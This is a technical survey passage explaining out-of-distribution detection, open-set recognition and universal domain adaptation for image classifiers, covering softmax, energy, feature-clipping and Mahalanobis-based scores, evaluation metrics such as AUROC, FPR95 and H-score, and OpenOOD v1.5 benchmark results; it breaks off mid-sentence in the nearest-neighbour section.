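# Screening unfamiliar inputs: out-of-distribution detection, open-set and universal domain adaptation, and the data they need

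## Familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and the data a screen may use

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes that it learned from labelled examples. In use it also receives pictures that belong to none of those classes, and without a further check it assigns them to one anyway. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising such inputs so that a system can reject them or hand them to a person. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a diagnostic system that encounters a disease missing from its training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of users uploading selfies to a food classifier. Two neighbouring fields, open-set recognition and domain adaptation, work on closely related problems but use their own names and testing practices.

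### From a photograph to a class

Take a classifier trained on photographs of dogs, frogs and birds. These are its known classes. A raccoon belongs to an unknown class, meaning one absent from the training data. The network passes a photograph through many layers, and the vector of numbers that it computes just before the last layer makes up the photograph's features. The last layer turns the features into one raw score per known class, the logits. A final function, the softmax, converts the logits $f_1, \dots, f_N$ into probabilities:

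$$p_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(f_j)}$$

Suppose a clear picture of a dog produces logits of 6 for dog, 2 for frog and 2 for bird. The exponentials are about 403, 7.4 and 7.4, so the probabilities are about 96%, 2% and 2%. The probabilities add up to 100% for any picture, because the sum in the denominator includes only the known classes. This leaves no probability for "none of these", so a picture of a raccoon is labeled dog, frog or bird, whichever has the highest probability.

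The softmax also ignores the overall level of the logits and uses only the differences between them. Logits of 1, −3 and −3 also give 96%, 2% and 2%. A raccoon that matches all three classes badly, but dog somewhat less badly than the others, can therefore be classified as "dog" with the same confidence as a real dog. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%. They attribute such high probabilities to the fast-growing exponential, which turns a small rise in one logit into a large change in the output.

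The raccoon comes from Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, who explained the same failure geometrically. They looked at linear classifiers, which separate dogs from frogs and birds with a plane. Everything on the dog side of the plane counts as dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training data. Their name for the danger is open space risk, and one way they define it is

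$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ equals 1 wherever the classifier outputs "dog" and 0 elsewhere, $O$ is the space far from known examples, and $S_O$ is a large ball that contains both that space and the training dogs. The ratio is the share of the "dog" region for which there is no evidence. For a linear classifier, whose "dog" region is a half-space, that share is most of the region. The last layer of a deep network is also linear, and training sets its boundaries only to separate the known classes.

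### Changes of look and changes of class

Domain shift, which many papers call covariate shift, changes how inputs look while the classes stay the same. Causes include a new camera, fog or a different hospital scanner. Category shift, or semantic shift, changes the set of classes, for example when raccoons appear or frogs disappear. In the notation of Yang and colleagues' survey, domain shift alters the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, and category shift alters the distribution of labels, $P(Y)$. Category shift also changes $P(X)$, since pictures of a new animal look different from pictures of the familiar ones.

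That overlap makes screening hard. A blurred dog and a sharp raccoon may both lie well away from the training photographs, but a useful screen accepts the dog because it is still a dog. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) insist on this in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detection methods. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that earlier tests either left out known classes with a changed look or counted them as OOD, which goes against the aim of building models that generalise. The 2021 survey allows, however, that in medical imaging, or in game-playing systems that cannot transfer to another environment, the right policy may be to refuse anything that departs from the training conditions. So whether a screen is wrong to reject a scan from a new machine depends on what the hospital wanted from the model.

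Unknown classes vary in how much they resemble the known ones. For the dog, frog and bird classifier, a fox is a near unknown and a page of handwriting is a far one. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, separated the two by type of shift. Near unknowns differ from the training data only in class, while far unknowns also differ obviously in domain. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, version 1.5 takes its near unknowns from similar collections of object photographs and its far ones from digits, textures and scenery. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues judged resemblance too ambiguous to use and grouped the test sets by how difficult detectors found them. "Near" therefore means "hard" on ImageNet, so a gap in detector performance between the two groups is not evidence that resemblance causes the difficulty.

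### Three lines of research

Open-set recognition began with the 2013 paper by Scheirer and colleagues. They asked for a recogniser that may answer "unknown", and proposed to train it by minimising open space risk together with the ordinary error on the training data. They also gave a measure of how open a problem is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

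The target classes are those the system has to identify. Openness is 13% if the three-animal classifier is tested on two additional animals, and 76% if the test contains a hundred classes in all. Bendale and Boult (2016) extended the idea to deep networks with OpenMax, a layer that estimates the probability that an input comes from an unknown class.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel. Their simplest score, the highest softmax probability, is still a standard baseline. They also showed that a detector can be tested easily by treating one existing dataset as known and others as unknown. For classification, Yang and colleagues regard out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and open-set recognition as the same problem, with different conventions for testing and training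 data. Researchers in open-set recognition usually split the classes of a single dataset into known and unknown, and they discourage extra training data because they want a guaranteed bound on open space risk. Researchers in OOD detection use other datasets as the unknowns and permit extra training data. Another dataset usually differs in look as well as in class, so a detector can succeed by picking up the change of look. Zhang and colleagues observe that most of the unknown datasets in the OOD literature are far from the known data.

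Domain adaptation addresses the other shift. It tries to make a model trained on labelled source data accurate on unlabelled target data from the environment where it will be used. The statistical problem is older than deep learning. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) cites a 2000 article by Hidetoshi Shimodaira on improving predictions under covariate shift. Classic methods assume that source and target contain the same classes. Without that assumption, the source label set $L_s$ and the target label set $L_t$ can be related in four ways, which the table illustrates for a source of dogs, frogs and birds.

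| Relation | Label sets | Example of a target |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | $L_s = L_t$ | dogs, frogs, birds |
| Partial | $L_t \subset L_s$ | dogs, frogs |
| Open | $L_s \subset L_t$ | dogs, frogs, birds, raccoons |
| Open-partial | the sets overlap, and neither contains the other | dogs, frogs, raccoons |

According to Fu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Detect Open Classes for Universal Domain Adaptation*, "open-set" originally described a setting in which both domains had classes of their own and the experimenter knew which classes they shared. Later authors narrowed the term to the case in the table. Panareda Busto, Iqbal and Gall (2019), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation for Image and Action Recognition*, applied the open setting to recognizing human actions as well as to images.

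Because the target data have no labels, the user often cannot tell which relation holds. *Universal Domain Adaptation* (You, Long and Cao, 2019) therefore dropped the requirement to know it. *Universal Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2020) says a universal method should handle all four relations, and its experiments show that a wrong guess can lower accuracy. One experiment tested DANN, a well-known closed-set method that pulls source and target features together, on VisDA, where the source is computer renderings and the target is real photographs. DANN raised accuracy from 46.3% to 69.1% when the classes were identical, but lowered it from 49.9% to 38.7% when some source classes were missing from the target.

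Making fewer assumptions does not make the problem easier, though. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of cross-domain detection, finds that closed-set methods force new classes into known ones, open-set methods are sensitive to the rejection threshold, and universal methods compound the errors of several uncertain estimates.

### Measures of success

A detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it seems, and rejects the input if the score passes a threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate known from unknown inputs, without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random unknown input gets a higher score than a random known one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the known inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and the unknown ones score 0.5 and 0.9, the unknown input scores higher in five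 of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it was 0.90 for Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise images even though the average confidence on them was 91%. Confidence on genuine digits was mostly higher still.

On this scale, the softmax baseline scores 0.76 for near unknowns and 0.85 for far ones on Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet test. On CIFAR-100, where they sorted the unknowns by content, it scores 0.80 for near and 0.78 for far. Unknowns that resemble the known classes are therefore not always harder to detect.

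A working system needs a threshold, and many papers therefore report FPR95. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines it as the share of unknown inputs accepted as known when the threshold accepts 95% of known inputs; lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", and a "positive" here is an input that the detector accepts as known. Zhang and colleagues instead count unknown inputs as positives, so FPR95 in their tables is the share of known inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of unknown ones. The term "false-alarm rate" avoids this ambiguity because it means the share of known inputs wrongly rejected, which is 5% by definition at a threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs.

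The share of alarms that are genuine depends on how common unknown inputs are, but AUROC and FPR95 do not. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive, 100 of them unknown, and the detector has an FPR95 of 40%. It rejects 5% of the 9,900 known inputs, raising 495 false alarms. It misses 40 of the unknown inputs and catches the other 60, so about one in nine of its 555 alarms is genuine. If half of the 10,000 inputs were unknown, the same detector would catch 3,000 of them and raise 250 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms would be genuine.

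Tests often resemble the second situation more than the first. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's trial of CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes, about two thirds of the test images were unknown. Hendrycks and Gimpel were aware of the problem, so they also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which does change with the proportion of unknown inputs. Some studies, including *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), test streams in which only 1% of inputs are unknown.

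Work on universal adaptation mostly uses the H-score, which Fu and colleagues introduced. It is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on known classes, $a_k$, and the accuracy in rejecting unknown ones, $a_u$:

$$H = \frac{2\,a_k\,a_u}{a_k + a_u}$$

With 80% accuracy on known classes and 40% on unknown ones, $H = 0.64 / 1.2$, or 53%. Earlier work usually averaged accuracy over all classes, counting "unknown" as one more class. That average would be 76% with ten known classes and almost 80% with a hundred, so a poor screen barely lowered it. The H-score, by contrast, falls to zero if either accuracy does. However, a known input lowers $a_k$ equally whether the system rejects it or assigns it to the wrong known class. The score also has no meaning when the target contains no unknown classes, so *Analysis of Pseudo-Labeling for Online Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation* (Schlachter, Fuss and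 Yang, 2025) reports plain accuracy in the partial setting. An H-score cannot be converted into an AUROC, which makes it difficult to compare results across the two fields.

### Five kinds of access to data

The approaches to screening differ in which data they call for. Papers often run together five kinds of access:

- the training data, while someone is building the detector;
- features or statistics of the training data, carried into use;
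- outside examples of outliers;
- the whole target set, available for repeated reading;
- a batch of incoming inputs.

Building almost any detector requires training data, or held-out data like it, if only to set the threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs. Some detectors also need training data once the system is in service, but the usual labels don't show which ones. Lu and colleagues divide methods into those that shape the model's training and those that take a trained model as it is. The second group includes post-hoc detectors, which add a score to the finished model. One post-hoc detector may need only the logits, while another compares each input with stored training features that must be deployed with the model.

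Compact summaries such as prototypes lie between these. A prototype is a vector that stands for a class, usually the mean of the class's features. In *GMM-COMET*, Schlachter and Yang (2026) call a method "source-free" only if adaptation begins with a standard trained model and nothing else from the source. This strict definition rules out even compact summaries. It also excludes several methods that never reread the source data but rely on a special training procedure or network design.

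Outside outliers are examples of what to reject, such as photographs of furniture shown to the animal classifier during training. The test is fair only if its unknown classes differ from those of the outliers. Zhang and colleagues admit that the two overlapped in the first version of their benchmark, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. Researchers can also use outliers to tune a detector. Liang and colleagues' detector, ODIN, works on a finished model without retraining, but they chose two of its settings using 1,000 held-out images from each unknown dataset they then tested it on. They report that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant.

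A method with access to the whole target set can look for structure in it. Saito and colleagues store the features of every target picture in a memory bank and repeatedly compare each picture with all the others and with the prototypes of the known classes. A few hundred raccoon photographs can then form their own cluster. However, someone has to collect the photographs before adaptation starts.

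"Batch" is the most ambiguous term of all. Saito and colleagues draw small batches of pictures from a set that remains available. In the streams that Schlachter and Yang study, each batch arrives only once and needs immediate answers. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026) write in *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* that OOD detection methods need entire batches at once. The sense they intend matters, because ODIN computes its score from a single picture. A small batch also represents the data less well than a whole target set, and Schlachter and colleagues give this as the reason whole-set methods do poorly on streams. They used batches of 64. If 1% of inputs are unknown and arrive at random, slightly more than half of such batches contain no unknown input.

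## Scoring one input from the model's own outputs

The least demanding approach to screening uses only the trained model and the single input. A network computes features and logits when it classifies a photograph, and a post-hoc detector turns these into a score. This avoids retraining the model, which Lu and colleagues describe as slow and expensive. The system stores no training pictures or past inputs, and it can score a photograph as soon as it arrives. Other photographs that arrive at the same time don't affect the score.

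Engineers still have to set the threshold beforehand on held-out data, along with any other settings the detector has. These values stay fixed in use, so the threshold can become unsuitable if the inputs drift.

### Scores computed from the logits

The maximum softmax probability, $\max_i p_i$, is the oldest of these scores. The system rejects an input when this score is low, and it needs only a threshold to do so. In the 2016 experiments of Hendrycks and Gimpel, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave photographs of scenes an average top probability of 72%, but most known objects got a higher one, and the AUROC was 0.95. The score did worse when the unknown inputs resembled the training data. For a model trained on newspaper text to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, the AUROC was 0.80 for tweets but only 0.61 for weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the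 score to find known inputs that the classifier gets wrong, with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10. A low maximum can therefore come from a known object that is hard to classify, such as an unclear photograph of a dog, as well as from an unknown one, such as a raccoon.

ODIN, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes two changes to this baseline. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, and it slightly alters the picture:

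$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{\exp(f_i(x)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(x)/T)}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\!\left(-\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\right)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change to each pixel. The score is the highest $S_i$ for the altered picture $\tilde{x}$.

Suppose a picture of a dog produces logits of 10 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for truck, while an unknown object produces 7, 4 and 4. The ordinary softmax gives the dog picture a top probability of 88% and the unknown object 91%, because the dog picture's cat logit is close to its dog logit. When the temperature $T$ is large, the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others. That gap is 6 for the dog and 3 for the unknown object, so the dog now scores higher. Liang and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 dog with this pattern and found little further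 benefit from temperatures above about 100.

The change to the picture shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the top probability. To a first approximation, the logarithm of the score rises by $\varepsilon$ times the total size of the gradient. Known pictures tended to have larger gradients, so their scores rose more. This adds a backward pass through the network and then a second forward pass.

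ODIN cut the FPR95 of one CIFAR-10 network from 34.7% to 4.3% when the unknowns were crops from a collection of small ImageNet photographs. It helped far less with near unknowns. When Liang and colleagues trained the same type of network on 80 CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as unknowns, ODIN cut FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

ODIN needs values for $T$ and $\varepsilon$ as well as a threshold. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that ODIN's original tuning produced a separate $\varepsilon$ for each unknown dataset, and proposes a search that uses only known images. In practice nobody has a sample of the unknown inputs that will arrive, so ODIN's original results are probably too favourable.

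Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, dropped the softmax and used the maximum logit, $\max_i f_i$, as the score. Their concern was classifiers with hundreds of similar classes. If two dog breeds both have a logit of 10 and every other class is far lower, each breed gets a probability of about 50%, so an ordinary dog looks unfamiliar even though its maximum logit is still 10. Using the maximum logit requires only a threshold.

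On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are quite distinct, the change made almost no difference. On Places365, which covers 365 kinds of scene, it raised the average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86, but most of that gain came from artificial images and textures. The AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98 for computer-generated blobs, but only from 0.61 to 0.64 for photographs of other kinds of scene.

The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses all the logits:

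$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i \exp(f_i(x)/T)$$

A lower energy means a more familiar input. With $T$ left at 1, the score has no settings apart from the threshold. Energy reflects the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. For example, logits of 10, 5 and 5 and logits of 3, −2 and −2 both give a maximum softmax probability of 0.987, because the differences between the logits are the same, but their energies are −10.01 and −3.01. The maximum logit also keeps the level (10 against 3). ODIN's temperature cannot recover it, because the differences still match after both sets of logits are divided by the same $T$.

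At $T = 1$ a simple identity connects the three scores:

$$\log \max_i p_i = E(x) + \max_i f_i(x)$$

Known inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so the two terms on the right partly cancel, and the softmax score loses some of the contrast between known and unfamiliar inputs. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 picture and a photograph of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

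Liu and colleagues also argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of known inputs, so that energy reflects how likely an input is under the training distribution. But the training loss, like the softmax, stays the same if every logit rises by the same amount, so it does not by itself determine an input's energy. The evidence for energy is therefore mainly experimental, and it is mixed. Averaged over six unknown datasets, using energy reduced a CIFAR-10 network's FPR95 from 51% to 33% but raised its AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. For pictures of textures, the AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

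### Clipping, pruning and scaling the features

A second group of methods adjusts the features first and then computes one of the scores above, usually energy. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, examined the features of an ImageNet network and found that known images activated them fairly evenly, whereas unknown images drove a few of them very high. The last layer turns such spikes into high logits. ReAct puts a ceiling $c$ on every feature:

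$$\bar{h}_i = \min(h_i, c)$$

Suppose a known picture has features of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, an unknown one has features of 0.2, 4.0 and 0.1, and each picture's top logit is the sum of its features. The unknown picture has the higher logit, 4.3 against 2.4. Capping each feature at 1 leaves the known picture's logit at 2.4 and lowers the unknown picture's to 1.3.

ReAct thus needs a clipping level in addition to the threshold. Sun and colleagues set it at a percentile of the feature values of known images, and chose the percentile using images of random noise rather than real unknowns. Clipping at the 90th percentile reduced the average FPR95 over four unknown datasets from 58% to 31%, but clipping at the 65th raised it to 75% because a level that low also clips many of the feature values of known images. Clipping at the 90th percentile lowered classification accuracy by 1.3 percentage points,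 but a system can avoid that loss by classifying accepted inputs with the unclipped features.

ASH, which Djurisic and colleagues published in 2023, works from the other end. It sets most of the values in a late layer to zero, starting with the smallest, and simplifies or rescales the rest. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) keeps ASH's scaling factor but drops the pruning. The resulting method, SCALE, multiplies every feature $a_j$ by $\exp(r)$, where

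$$r = \frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sum_{a_j > P_p(a)} a_j}$$

and $P_p(a)$ is the $p$-th percentile of that input's own features. The ratio is large when the features are evenly spread and close to 1 when a few of them dominate. Take a known picture with features of 1.3, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7 and an unknown one with 3.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both sets add up to 4. If the denominator includes the top two features, $r$ is 1.67 for the known picture and 1.08 for the unknown one, so SCALE multiplies their features by about 5.3 and 2.9. Both ASH and SCALE need a percentile and a threshold. Because SCALE enlarges all features equally, it leaves the order of the classes intact, at least where the constant terms of the last layer are small.

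The 2023 paper reports that SCALE beat the rescaling version of ASH on every dataset and network tested, and gives a theoretical reason why pruning should hurt. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) disputes that reason. Pruning helps if the largest features account for a bigger share of the total in known inputs than in unknown ones, and scaling helps if the share is smaller. On three of four benchmarks, the 2026 paper found that pruning separated known from unknown inputs better over a broad range of percentiles. It also found that scaling fails when features can be negative, because positive and negative values then cancel in the sums and $r$ no longer measures how concentrated the features are.

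Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. They assumed various distributions for the features of unknown inputs and calculated the best adjustment for each. Clipping large values was useful when the unknown data were noisy, and removing small values was useful when the unknown features had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. Each method therefore relies on an assumption about the unknown inputs, even though applying it requires no examples of them.

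Gradient scores look at how strongly an input would change the model if the model were to learn from it. GradNorm, from Huang and colleagues (2021), measures how far the softmax probabilities are from a uniform distribution over the $K$ known classes, and takes the gradient of that distance with respect to the last layer's weights $W$. If the distance is the divergence of the softmax from the uniform distribution $u$, the size of the gradient works out as

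$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial\, \text{KL}(u \,\|\, p)}{\partial W} \right\rVert_1 = \Big(\sum_i |h_i|\Big) \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|p_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\big|\Big)$$

The first factor is the total size of the features $h$, and the second is the confidence of the prediction. An input with a low product is treated as suspicious. The score needs only a threshold, and in this form it requires no backward pass.

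### Results on OpenOOD v1.5

Most of these papers chose their own test sets, so the comparison by Zhang and colleagues is more informative than the original results. They tested about 40 methods under common rules. For CIFAR, they averaged results over three training runs of a small network, and for ImageNet they used a standard pretrained ResNet-50. They chose each method's settings on separate validation images, including unknown ones. The table gives the AUROC.

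| Score | Settings besides the threshold | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | none | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| ODIN | temperature, size of input change | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Maximum logit | none | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy | none if T = 1 | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| GradNorm | none | 0.549 | 0.576 | 0.730 | 0.903 |
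| ReAct | clipping level | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | pruning percentile | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

Newer scores detect far unknowns on ImageNet much better than the 2016 baseline does. ASH gains more than ten points on far unknowns but only two on near ones. Some of the gap between the two ImageNet columns follows from the definition of "near", which means "hard" there, but the definition doesn't explain why seven years of work improved detection of far unknowns so much more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers designed and tested their methods mainly on far unknowns.

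The ranking also changes between datasets. ASH is the best score in the table on ImageNet and the second worst on CIFAR-10, where GradNorm is little better than chance. ODIN, no longer tuned separately for each unknown dataset, beats the softmax baseline in only one of the four columns, far unknowns on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, every score except GradNorm is between 0.78 and 0.81 for both near and far unknowns. The maximum logit and ReAct add almost no running time to classification, whereas Zhang and colleagues list ASH among the methods that can be far slower.

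Better training of the model helped with near unknowns more than a better scoring method did. When Zhang and colleagues used an ImageNet network trained with AugMix, which artificially varies the training pictures, ASH's AUROC for near unknowns rose from 0.782 to 0.822, the highest of any method they tested. Using a better-trained model requires control over training, or at least a choice between finished models.

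Mondal and colleagues extended the comparison in 2026 with their own score, which reshapes the features with a piecewise linear function. Their figures for the older methods match those of Zhang and colleagues, so they are not an independent check. Their method came first on ImageNet, with 0.782 for near unknowns and 0.962 for far ones, though it narrowly beat ASH only on the far group. It has seven settings to tune, and the unknown images used for tuning on ImageNet come from the same collection as one of the far test sets.

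Scores that do well on one type of network can fail on another. In a separate test with eight unknown datasets, Mondal and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The AUROC of the rescaling version of ASH dropped from 0.90 to 0.19, meaning that unknown images usually looked more familiar than known ones. This may be the same failure that *Ranked Activation Shift* describes, since the features of such transformers can be negative. On the transformer, Energy scored 0.68 and the old softmax baseline scored 0.77.

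Most of these scores become less reliable when known objects change in appearance. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known ImageNet classes to the test, and counted them as known. The softmax baseline's AUROC for near unknowns fell from 0.76 to 0.61, and most other detectors also lost more than 0.10. Mondal and colleagues found that the energy score separated restyled pictures of known objects from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.76 for near unknowns. A detector may therefore flag a drawing of a known animal more readily than a photograph of an unfamiliar one. Mondal and colleagues count flagging restyled pictures as a success, because predictions on them are often unreliable, while Zhang and colleagues count it as a fault.

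Because no single score is clearly best, one option is to combine several. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) compared 28 scores in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* and found that some duplicate each other while others pick up different information. In their simplest scheme, comparing each score with its own threshold gives one vote, and a tie means the input is rejected. They report that combinations clearly outperform single scores, but choosing a good combination requires examples of unknown inputs or a substitute for them.

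Mondal and colleagues also rank detectors that use the training data. The top-ranked detector on CIFAR-10 compares each input with stored training features. Its AUROC was 0.906 for near unknowns and 0.930 for far ones, compared with 0.880 and 0.912 for the best score in the table above. On ImageNet, the same detector scored only 0.711 for near unknowns, less than the softmax baseline.

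## Comparing an input with the training data

An ImageNet network such as ResNet-50 turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 independent directions in the feature space have no effect on the logits. A picture's features can move a long way in those directions without changing its softmax, energy or maximum-logit score. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work that used this method to produce images unlike any known object while the classifier's confidence remained high.

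The main argument for keeping a record of the training data is that whether an input's position in the feature space is unusual depends on where the known pictures lie, and the input's own features don't contain that information. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) contains an accidental illustration. In a test on scanned documents, memos served as the unknown class even though the model had trained on them. Two detectors of the kind described below had AUROCs of 0.555 and 0.634. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data, retrained the model and rebuilt the record, the same detectors reached 0.937 and 0.924. But retraining also changed the features, so the record does not account for the whole improvement.

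### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarise the training data with one mean per class and a single covariance matrix. They run each training picture through the finished network, average the features $h_i$ within each class, and then measure how the features vary around those averages:

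$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

The score of a new input with features $h$ is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$M(h) = \min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance shortens distances in directions where known pictures vary a lot and lengthens them where known pictures vary little.

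Suppose a network has two features and the training dogs lie at (7, 5), (13, 5), (10, 4) and (10, 6). Their mean is (10, 5), the variances are 4.5 and 0.5, and the covariance between the two features is zero. The frogs form the same pattern around a distant mean, so the shared covariance matrix is the same. A new dog at (16, 5) is 6 units from the dog mean and a raccoon at (10, 8) is 3 units away, so the dog looks more unfamiliar by Euclidean distance. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 36/4.5 = 8 for the dog and 9/0.5 = 18 for the raccoon, so the raccoon looks more unfamiliar by this measure.

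All classes share one covariance matrix, partly because ImageNet has about 1,300 training pictures per class, too few to give each class an invertible covariance matrix for 2,048 features.

Lee and colleagues justify the score by assuming that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with the shared covariance. They suggest that a softmax network's features may be roughly Gaussian, because under this assumption the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. However, softmax probabilities do not imply Gaussian features, since other distributions also lead to them.

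In their test of a CIFAR-10 network on photographs of house numbers, the basic Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 67.5% for the softmax baseline and 13.5% for ODIN. The Mahalanobis figure fell to 3.6% when they added an ODIN-style change to the picture and combined distances from several layers, using weights learned on validation samples. Later researchers mostly returned to using only the last layer's features. Wang and colleagues found that including earlier layers reduced the average AUROC on one ImageNet network to 0.56, although *TrustMix* (2026) reports that intermediate layers help in deeper networks.

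This kind of record is also easy to extend. Lee and colleagues add a new class, such as raccoons, by computing its mean and updating the shared covariance, without retraining the network.

### When the Gaussian summary misleads

The Mahalanobis distance does less well on near unknowns. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, explain why by splitting the distance into independent directions:

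$$(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu) = \sum_d \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

Here $l_d$ is the input's deviation along direction $d$, and $\lambda_d$ is the variance of the known features in that direction. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, pictures from CIFAR-10 differed from known pictures in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, but there were so many of these that summing over them obscured the difference.

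The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background term:

$$\text{RMD}(h) = \min_c M_c(h) - M_0(h)$$

$M_c$ is the distance to class $c$, and $M_0$ is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, regardless of class. The two terms nearly cancel in directions that do not distinguish the classes. Subtracting $M_0$ raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81 on the CIFAR test, and from 0.53 to 0.69 on a test with genomic data. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the plain distance did better, with an AUROC of 0.944 against 0.931 for the relative distance. They suspect that fine-tuning had removed most of the uninformative directions.

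*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports a related problem. Moving the covariance towards the identity matrix made the Gaussian model fit the known data less well but steadily improved detection. Using the identity matrix itself is equivalent to using plain distance. *COMBOOD* (2026) has a setting that makes the same adjustment by adding a constant to the diagonal of the covariance. Lee and colleagues had found that the Mahalanobis distance worked better than plain distance when the unknown inputs were small ImageNet photographs. Both results can be right, because dividing by the variance helps when unknown inputs deviate where known ones hardly vary, like the raccoon in the example, and hurts when they deviate where known ones vary most.

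The length of the feature vector causes a separate problem. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that in some networks this length varies far more than a Gaussian with a shared covariance would allow. Inputs with short vectors then get small distances whether they are known or not. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, which explains why the detector misses some inputs that should be easy to detect.

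They fix this by dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score. For one transformer, this lowered FPR95 on a cleaned set of unknown ImageNet photographs from 58.2% to 31.3%. It helped 41 of 44 ImageNet networks, and two of the three exceptions came from a training recipe whose feature lengths were already well behaved. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) varies the amount of rescaling and chooses it using only known data. *MahaVar* (2026) keeps the Gaussian summary but also uses the spread of an input's distances to the different class means.

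### Nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, make no assumption about the shape of a class. They store the feature vector of every training picture, scaled to length 1. For a new input, they compute its distance to every stored vector and use the $k$-th smallest distance, $r_k$, as the score.

Measuring the distance to the nearest training example helps when a class has no members near its mean. Suppose half the training images of dogs are close-ups with a value of −5 on some feature, and the other half are full-length pictures with a value of 5. The class mean is 0, so a Mahalanobis detector rates an input at 0 as perfectly familiar, although the nearest dog image is 5 units away.

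The distance $r_k$ also serves as an estimate of how densely the training data fill the surrounding space:

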